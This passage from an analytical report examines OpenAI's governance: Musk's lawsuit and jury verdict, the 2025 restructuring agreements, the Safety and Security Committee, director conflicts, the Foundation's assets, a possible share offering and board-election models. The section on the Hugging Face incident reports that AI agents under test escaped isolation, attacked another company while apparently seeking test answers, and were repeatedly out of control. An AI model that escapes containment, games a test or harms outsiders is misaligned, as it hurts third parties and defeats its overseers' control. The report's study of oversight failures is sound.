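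Both terms are vaguer than they look. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left its directors a lot of discretion. The original corporation has always been a nonprofit, but Musk's real complaint was that its work had moved elsewhere. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, then transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to it. OpenAI could say it had kept its word if the promise was only that a charity would stay in charge, but it broke the promise in 2019 if the research was meant to happen inside the charity.

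Musk's own conduct also weakened his case. In February 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, as a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI later chose for its business. In February 2025 he and other buyers offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets while he was asking the court to stop its conversion.

### From 26 claims to three

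By November 2024 Musk's complaint had grown to 26 claims, with xAI and Shivon Zilis as additional plaintiffs. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the conversion while the case continued, but offered an early trial on the charity claims because of the public interest. She postponed the antitrust claims indefinitely, as Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, reported. The racketeering claims failed that August, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), and Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). These were the main claims:

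| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft illegally shared board members | The judge dismissed it in March 2025, because the people concerned had left before Musk raised it |
| OpenAI's directors engaged in self-dealing | The judge dismissed it in March 2025, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members |
| Racketeering | The judge dismissed it in August 2025 |
| Microsoft interfered with a contract | Microsoft won in January 2026 |
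| Fraud | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Went to the jury |
| Unjust enrichment | Went to the jury |
| Microsoft aided the breach of trust | Went to the jury |
| Antitrust | Left for a possible second phase |

The self-dealing claim failed because Musk and Zilis were no longer on OpenAI's board. California lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue over self-dealing, but both had lost their membership when they left the board. They could not rely on *Turner v. Victoria* because they had not sued before leaving.

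### Why the judge let a donor sue

Musk therefore had to sue as a donor. Connecticut's highest court had denied the donor standing in *Herzog*, but Gonzalez Rogers found California law more permissive. She began with *Holt*, in which Justice Traynor allowed people with a special interest in a charity to supplement the attorney general's work. He also remarked that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have such an interest.

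She then relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The university had taken the money but had not hired anyone qualified. Finally, she cited the newest edition of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, which says that a settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, may sue to enforce it.

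OpenAI objected that *Holt* had relied on an older edition, which specifically ruled out suits by settlors, and that California had never adopted the change. The judge answered that California courts regularly follow the newer edition. Her reading is plausible, but a federal judge's view of state law does not bind California courts, so another donor could face the same objection.

Musk had also given his money indirectly, mostly through donor-advised funds. A donor to one of these funds takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still advise the fund on which charities to support. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in what happened to the money. It cited a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue over the fees a fund had charged. Gonzalez Rogers thought that case was different because the donor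 had no right to advise on fees, whereas Musk had advised his funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She added that OpenAI's rule would greatly reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts.

The judge also treated Musk's right to advise as part of his special interest in OpenAI. This is the weaker part of her reasoning, because choosing where a gift goes is different from supervising the charity that receives it.

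Even with standing, Musk needed to show that his gifts had created a trust. A gift does so when it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said that Musk had only supported its general mission. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donor's specific purpose can match what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital for medical research, for example, creates a trust even if the hospital already does research. She had earlier called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", and she left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had attached his two terms to his gifts.

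The ruling could help other donors to charities with a narrow mission, because their gifts will often have a purpose specific enough to create a trust. It could also lead to some of the lawsuits that colleges feared in *Herzog*. Donors would still need evidence of their terms, and few have emails in which they threatened to withhold millions of dollars.

### What the attorneys general did

Musk and Zilis asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for permission to sue as relators, but he had not replied by March 2025. They also wanted him to join them as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when he did not respond. Law360 lists a motion by Bonta to dismiss the case and a friend-of-the-court brief by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general.

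Both officials accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but the judge still sent Musk's claims to trial three months later. Their approval did not prevent a private suit, just as the attorney general's approval of the medical college's plan had not stopped the trustees from suing in *Holt*. The judge also held that California's charity statute applied to OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because it had built up its charitable assets in California and ran its main activities there.

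At the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers told jurors that the Foundation operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. This was a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody was supervising the charity, but it was less relevant to Musk's complaint, because the restructuring agreements govern OpenAI's later conduct and do not settle what its founders promised him in 2017.

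### What Musk wanted the court to do

Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would seek nothing for himself. He wanted the court to:

- hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments on safety and open research
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both him and Brockman as officers of the company
- make Altman and Brockman give the charity their shares and other personal gains
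- make Microsoft and others return what they had gained at the charity's expense
- undo the restructuring

Musk sought as much as $134 billion for the charity, according to Fortune. But he did not ask the court to replace the nonprofit's other directors. The directors who had approved the restructuring would have controlled the money and would also have chosen Altman's successor if the board kept its usual powers.

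Musk also wanted the court to keep authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected the founding commitments. This would have put an outsider above the board for the first time, with the power to punish disobedience as contempt of court. A judge would also have had to decide whether particular AI models were safe enough to release.

### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk had agreed that the jury would only advise the judge and that any remedies would come in a separate phase. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026)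 reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026). As a result, nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken its terms. The jury also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

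Each deadline ran from the time when Musk discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. He added Microsoft to the case later than OpenAI, so the cut-off for that claim was later too. The American Bazaar gives the three cut-off dates, which fit into the history like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
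| September 2017 | Musk tells the founders he may be funding their start-up for free |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement; Musk asks him to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
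| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim |
| 14 November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how much until 2023. He had some evidence for this. In 2019 Altman told him that investors "should never expect a profit", and Altman does not seem to have told him that the nonprofit's assets had been transferred or that investors' profits could exceed $250 billion before the nonprofit received its share. In January the judge had thought the argument strong enough to go to trial. But it is hard to reconcile with Musk's public comment about Microsoft, made 11 months before the earliest cut-off.

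The 2025 restructuring is harder to reconcile with the verdict, because it happened after Musk sued. OpenAI's lawyer argued that any trust had ended with Musk's last payment in September 2020, KTVU reported. The jurors did not have to decide whether they agreed. If courts accepted that argument, a charity could wait for a donor to stop giving and then ignore the donor's terms.

Time limits are a particular problem for donors when a charity changes in small steps, because the first step may not be a breach, and by the time the change is obvious it may be too late to sue. Musk had more warning than most donors, since Altman had sent him the plans for the subsidiary.

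### After the verdict

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". The jury made no such finding. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although she had twice upheld his right to sue as a donor.

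Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal by late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). One difficulty is that appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and when Musk should have known about the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. He would also normally have to wait for the whole case to end before appealing, unless the judge entered a separate judgment on the charity claims.

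The rest of the case was still pending in July, when the judge issued an order that could let the antitrust claims go forward (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). The second phase of the case also includes OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of harassment and of making a sham bid for the company.

### A competitor as the charity's enforcer

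OpenAI said from the start that Musk was using the courts to help xAI. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor", according to TIME (2026). Musk promised to take no money, but removing OpenAI's chief executive, undoing its corporate structure and making it share its research would all have helped xAI, whoever received the damages.

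The accusation about Musk's motives may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) noted that Gonzalez Rogers kept Musk's motives separate from the question of whether OpenAI was following its charitable purposes. A more practical concern is that a rival who sues decides which claims to press and when to settle, and could drop a strong claim about the mission in return for something that helps its own business.

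Few other people could have taken the case this far. Musk could afford years of litigation and, as a party, could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Testimony at the trial made public, for example, the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for delays. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, submitted a brief, which Microsoft opposed.

The documents also included Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if the founders changed the structure three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. The notes are strong evidence that Brockman had doubts while he was reassuring Musk, though OpenAI did not create the subsidiary until 16 months later. These notes mattered most to the fraud claims, which Musk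 dropped.

When Altman shared plans for a commercial venture in March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

A document from February 2022 may be the most important one for judging the nonprofit's board. Altman was then discussing a restructuring with Microsoft, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", the danger that a charity ends up serving private interests. Altman assured Congress about the nonprofit's control 15 months later, and OpenAI did not publish its plan to end that control until December 2024.

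## OpenAI's first year under the agreements, October 2025 – December 2026

The restructuring agreements took effect on 28 October 2025. They left the OpenAI Foundation with the power to choose OpenAI Group's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with the power to halt a model's release. Over the next year, the committee's chair testified that the committee had twice asked for delays, and the Foundation became the largest charity in the United States by assets. Some of OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test and attacked another company. In November 2026, California's attorney general, who had accepted the restructuring, sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

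### What outsiders could check

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the agreements in September 2026. The review's five signatories work for two campaign groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, and they had wanted stronger terms from the start. Their verdicts were still fairly cautious:

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds the Class N stock; OpenAI still publishes its Charter |
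| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; directors' training |
| Partly compliant, or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule on safety; staff for the Foundation; an independent majority |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the yearly report |

The campaigners found no definite breach, but they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. They presumed compliance with eight others mainly because they had seen no sign of a problem, though in several cases an outsider would be unlikely to see one.

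The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published for the first anniversary, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is a fair summary of the board's membership, but some of the report card's other criticisms are weaker. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, although the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate had not mentioned safety since 2020. It also says OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since the restructuring, but the four teams it lists closed over roughly two years, so some closed before the agreements.

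OpenAI could answer both groups in OpenAI Group's yearly report on the mission. It had published no such report by 3 September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the agreements' first anniversary. The agreements set no date for the report, so OpenAI might argue that it needs time to write about a year that has only just ended. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had and what managers had told it about safety failures.

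### The committee's two delays

Most of what the public knows about the SSC comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

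This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever managers propose. But Kolter's account leaves out which models were involved, how long they were delayed and what worried the committee. The SSC is older than the restructuring, so one or both requests may have come before the agreements strengthened its position. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

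Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps the SSC supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. The SSC may be borrowing experts from OpenAI Group, as the agreements allow, but neither organisation has published the contract that would cover this.

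The agreements oblige OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. If the committee were short of staff, the board would therefore be partly at fault for not asking for more. The *OpenAI Report Card* incorrectly says the agreements oblige the Foundation itself to staff the committee properly.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggested one reason it might not ask. When asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety". He accurately described where the researchers work, but he didn't mention the committee that the agreements give the Foundation to check that work.

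### Nine of eleven directors

The Foundation had nine directors when the restructuring closed, and all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Larry Summers has since left. In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both also joined OpenAI Group's board, which increased the overlap between the two boards.

On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director by appointing Paul Christiano to its own board only. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and was one of the founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the Foundation acted at the last minute and for publicity, because OpenAI was then being criticised for its safety record. But six weeks ahead is hardly the last minute, and a director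 chosen for publicity can still do the job well.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem than the timing. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they can outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, on anything, including who fills the next vacancy.

Unlike an outside critic, Christiano could probably sue his fellow directors under California's charity statute, because he is a director himself. He would have fewer divided loyalties than a director who also had duties to the company. *Turner v. Victoria* would protect his suit once he had filed it.

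### The directors' other businesses

Six of the nine directors who serve on both boards have reported commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card* describe these:

| Director | Reported interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy |
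| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

If these ties disqualified a director, only three of OpenAI Group's nine directors would count as independent, two short of the majority the agreements require. If only employees and managers are excluded, every director except Altman counts as independent, and OpenAI easily meets the requirement.

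OpenAI has answered the charge of conflicts largely by pointing to its procedure, under which OpenAI Group's own board decides who counts as independent. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed who sits on the three committees whose members must all be independent directors. Outsiders cannot tell how the board reached its decisions about the directors in the table.

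Some of the interests matter more than others. Nubank and BNY may want better models from OpenAI, but AI-assisted hacking would also badly hurt a bank, so Vélez and Vince wouldn't necessarily favour a risky release. Ogunlesi's firm gains when AI companies use more computing power, and a long pause would reduce that use. Altman's stakes in other companies are a more direct problem, because he helps run OpenAI, which decides whether to buy from them.

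About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls such deals "self-dealing". We would need to know the size of each stake, whether the owners took part in the decision, and whether Cerebras offered a fair price to judge that charge. Deals with directors' companies can be lawful, and Ostrower's survey found them common among large charities.

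The House Oversight Committee also opened an investigation into the question, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public share sales, to examine Altman's interests before any share offering.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet without permission and began to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Staff noticed the messages but did not understand their significance. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own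 models were responsible.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its services, and promised to isolate testing further, tighten limits on internet access and increase monitoring.

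The SSC is responsible for overseeing how OpenAI Group develops models as well as how it releases them, so these tests fell within its remit. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee at the time about the messages in May, the warning in June or the decision to resume in July. It has said only that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation. Overseeing it is a proper job for the SSC, but the investigation should also cover whether the SSC was paying attention, and the committee is badly placed to judge that.

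If managers told the committee nothing before the attack, it was poorly informed, like the board that dismissed Altman. If they told it and it still let testing resume, its judgement was at fault, and better information would not have helped. The minutes of its meetings between May and July would probably show which happened.

The incident also showed that the committee's best-known power, its power over releases, may come too late to prevent harm. The committee has a natural chance to object to a release because it has a date and staff have to ask for approval. But a test inside the company can begin at any time, well before the model is ready for release.

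Not For Private Gain argues that the incident may mean OpenAI Group broke the rule that its directors consider only the mission on matters of safety and security. That is possible, but the rule applies to directors, and staff made the known decisions in June and July. If no director took part, OpenAI Group may have technically complied with the rule even though its employees took the risks the rule was meant to prevent.

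OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, requires a review at least once a year, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore does not reflect the SSC's new place in the Foundation or its power to require safety measures. In August OpenAI promised an update and paused some work on Astra, a model in development that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

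A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is unclear whether the SSC asked for this, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The decision is encouraging, whoever made it. But if managers already wanted to hold the model back, the episode reveals little about the committee, whose power matters most when managers want to go ahead.

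### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026. At the end of the month, his office announced a subpoena for documents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

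California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not properly monitor its tests of models it knew were dangerous. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign governments' health databases. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public.

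The difference of more than 50 looks bad, but some of those incidents may have been minor. Bonta says he can't tell, because OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all of them and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI had not commented on the lawsuit when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) was published on the day of filing. In its earlier account of the attack, OpenAI accepted that the models bypassed its controls, so the dispute is likely to be about what the company should have foreseen and what it told the public. No court has ruled on the allegations.

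Bonta relied on two laws that apply to any business. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, and lets a court order those responsible to stop it. The title page of the complaint cites neither charity law nor the October 2025 memorandum.

That choice makes good practical sense. To prove that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, Bonta would have to show what they knew, and courts usually defer to directors who acted in good faith. To show that OpenAI misled people, he can compare its public statements with its conduct. OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum, but the Unfair Competition Law still applies to it. A charity case might also have been awkward for Bonta, because it would have suggested that the agreement he had negotiated a year earlier was not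 working.

The choice also has drawbacks. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the court could reach a much larger figure by counting misleading statements or the people who read them. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable money. Bonta is also known to have requested court orders and the return of improper profits, but none of these remedies would remove a director.

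The lawsuit is also a discouraging sign about the access that Bonta obtained in 2025. His office's regular meetings with OpenAI did not give him the facts he wanted about these incidents, so he had to use subpoenas, which he could have served even on a company that no charity controlled. Nothing about the meetings is public, so they may have been useful in other ways.

Other officials have also treated OpenAI as an ordinary company. Florida's attorney general sued it in June 2026 over alleged deception and harm to users. That month 42 state attorneys general began a joint investigation into matters including user safety and data, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In October the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A case under charity law could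 still follow, since Bonta had confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack became known.

### The largest charity in the country

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion on paper, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation has. The total consists of shares in OpenAI Group worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. These figures come from the Foundation's 2025 tax return, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes in a quotation.

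Its grants are still small by comparison. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Over eight months of 2026 it approved another $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. The OpenAI Foundation lists medical research and "AI resilience" among its priorities. The latter is its name for technical work on making the most of AI while limiting the risks.

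The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not subject to the rule that private foundations generally pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. For a foundation with $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion. At the pace of those eight months, the OpenAI Foundation would approve $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.9 per cent. The comparison is particularly unfair for 2025, when it held its new shares for only two months. A new organisation also needs time to hire people who can judge grants, and shares in a private company are harder to sell than listed ones.

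Not For Private Gain argues that the OpenAI Foundation is spending too slowly for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI so soon. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money spent now on preparing for AGI could achieve much more than the same amount spent in 2036. The argument is weaker for medical research, where a grant made in ten years could still do a great deal of good.

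Another risk is that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, which will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have contributed as companies. If OpenAI Group would have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved the company's shareholders money and added nothing to the mission. Most of the directors who decide which budget to use sit on both boards.

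### What a public offering would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its ordinary shares. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose OpenAI Group's directors. In 2002, by contrast, the Milton Hershey School Trust could not have sold its stake without giving up control of the company.

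Selling would weaken the Foundation's position in one respect, however, because its ordinary shares help it to block the two-thirds vote by which shareholders can remove directors. If each share carries one vote, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 67% |

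The first row shows the position when the restructuring closed. By Not For Private Gain's calculation, the second is close to the present position if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. Even in the last row, the Foundation would choose the replacements, and a two-thirds vote is difficult to organise among thousands of public shareholders. But investors who won such a vote could remove up to a third of the board each year, or three of nine directors, for putting the mission first. If the Foundation sold shares to make more grants, such removals would gradually become easier.

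An offering does not have to change the Class N stock or the SSC's contract, but investors or their bankers may ask for changes. The Foundation would have to approve most changes to its voting rights and notify the attorneys general before accepting any material reduction in them. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm in advance that both the stock and the contract will remain in place.

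Outsiders would probably learn more about OpenAI from a public offering, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish a document describing its directors' interests and the risks in its structure. Much of what the public knows about who controls Anthropic comes from such a document. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition campaigned against the restructuring, want the SEC to delay OpenAI's offering or attach conditions to it until the company has fully disclosed these risks. They are worried because the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

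A listing would also let many more investors sue over the directors' balancing duty. Shareholders now need a 2 per cent stake to do so, which was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. Some of those investors may care about the mission, but directors can expect more complaints that they have given it too much weight. On safety and security issues, the directors could answer that they may consider only the mission, so both sides would have a reason to argue over which issues count.

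## Proposals to change who chooses and removes directors

The OpenAI Foundation's directors would still elect their own successors after a stock-market listing. Some reformers would give that choice to members, public officials or citizens drawn by lot. Others would leave it with the directors but change how long they serve, which other boards they can join and what help they have.

### Elections by members

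The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies experiment with giving decision-making power to the people involved with them, including developers and users. At a company controlled by a charity, one way to do this would be to let those people vote for the charity's directors. But if few of them vote, a small, organised group can win the election.

The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, came close enough to this in 2004 to alarm its leaders. Candidates who wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration ran for its board, where five of the 15 seats were open. Some sitting directors already sympathised with these candidates, so their opponents feared they would win control. Groups outside the club had urged people who shared the candidates' views on immigration to join it and vote. After months of national publicity, more than a fifth of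 members voted, compared with about a tenth in an ordinary year, and the insurgents lost by wide margins. Sitting directors can influence an election too, and the insurgents complained that the club's leaders had used their position to campaign against them.

Turnout can be lower still when nobody raises an alarm. At the nonprofit behind the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, 14.5 per cent of eligible members voted in 2025, down from 22.8 per cent the year before, according to the Organization for Transformative Works' *2025 OTW Election Statistics* (2025). An alternative is to divide the seats between constituencies. The Internet Society (2025), which promotes an open internet, lets its local chapters elect one group of trustees and its member organisations another, while an outside technical body picks others. The last column below gives the smallest bloc that would have been a majority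 of those voting, as a share of everyone eligible:

| Election | Eligible | Voted | Turnout | Smallest majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society chapters, 2025 | 121 | 113 | 93% | 57 (47%) |
| Internet Society organisations, 2025 | 76 | 47 | 62% | 24 (32%) |
| Organization for Transformative Works, 2025 | 15,138 | 2,197 | 14.5% | 1,099 (7%) |
| Sierra Club, 2004 | About 750,000 | About 171,000 | 23% | About 86,000 (11%) |

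Constituencies produce much better turnout, but a campaigner would need to win over only a few dozen organisations. Whoever decides which organisations count as members also has a lot of influence over the result.

The harder question for OpenAI is who the members would be, since its charity exists for all of humanity. Its employees know the most about its models, but many own shares, and almost all employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023. OpenAI has far more users than employees, but users may care more about better products than about safety, and the company controls the easiest way to reach them.

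### Wikimedia's advisory vote

*The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, fills its 12 board seats. Volunteer editors and affiliated groups vote on six of them, but their votes are officially only recommendations, and the board makes the final decision. The board chooses five more members itself for their expertise and reserves one seat for Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales.

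The Wikimedia Foundation's bylaws once provided for community voting, but in 2020 the board proposed replacing this with a vaguer "nomination process". Wales objected that the board's biggest problem was too little community control, not too little expertise, and said he would support only a version that explicitly included voting. The board unanimously approved the vaguer wording. It kept holding votes, and close to 6,000 people took part in 2024, according to Meta-Wiki's *Preliminary results of the 2024 Wikimedia Foundation Board of Trustees elections* (2024). *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12 candidates ran for four seats that year.

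In 2025, 17 people applied for two seats on the board. Twelve were eligible, and the affiliates shortlisted six. On 1 October the board adopted a review policy that let it consider whether a candidate might damage the foundation's reputation. Two days later, and five days before voting began, it used its power over the ballot to remove two of the six, Ravan Al-Taie and Lane Rasberry. A newspaper had accused Al-Taie of anti-Israel bias, and she replied that it had mistranslated and distorted her words. Rasberry said the board had told him he lacked experience of collective decision-making, although he had edited for more than 15 years. More than 200 people and 20 groups signed petitions supporting one or both.

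The vote went ahead with four candidates. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, report that Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński won. In July 2026 the board proposed going further by admitting only candidates with at least two years' recent experience in certain posts, such as seats on Wikipedia's arbitration committees or the boards of its affiliates. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*, point out that this would exclude ordinary editors who have never held office.

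Directors have good reasons to check candidates, who will owe the charity legal duties and may see confidential information. *2025-03-20* (2025), the minutes of a board meeting at the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, records a milder example of such checks. The directors followed the results of their members' polls, but only after excluding candidates who had not signed a board agreement in time. A deadline is easier to apply fairly than a judgement about someone's reputation.

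James Heilman, whom Wikimedia's board removed as a trustee about ten years earlier, proposed a compromise in which elected volunteers would sign confidentiality agreements, see the evidence against a candidate and oversee decisions about who could stand. This would protect private information without letting directors choose their own challengers. For now, Wikimedia's German affiliate is right to call the board "self-perpetuating", because no vote can seat a trustee without the board's agreement.

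### Appointment by judges or politicians

Hawaii's Bishop Estate shows the risk of letting respected outsiders choose trustees. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land in trust to support schools, now called the Kamehameha Schools. Her will asked the justices of the kingdom's supreme court to fill vacancies among the five trustees. After Hawaii became a state, the justices of the state supreme court continued to do this.

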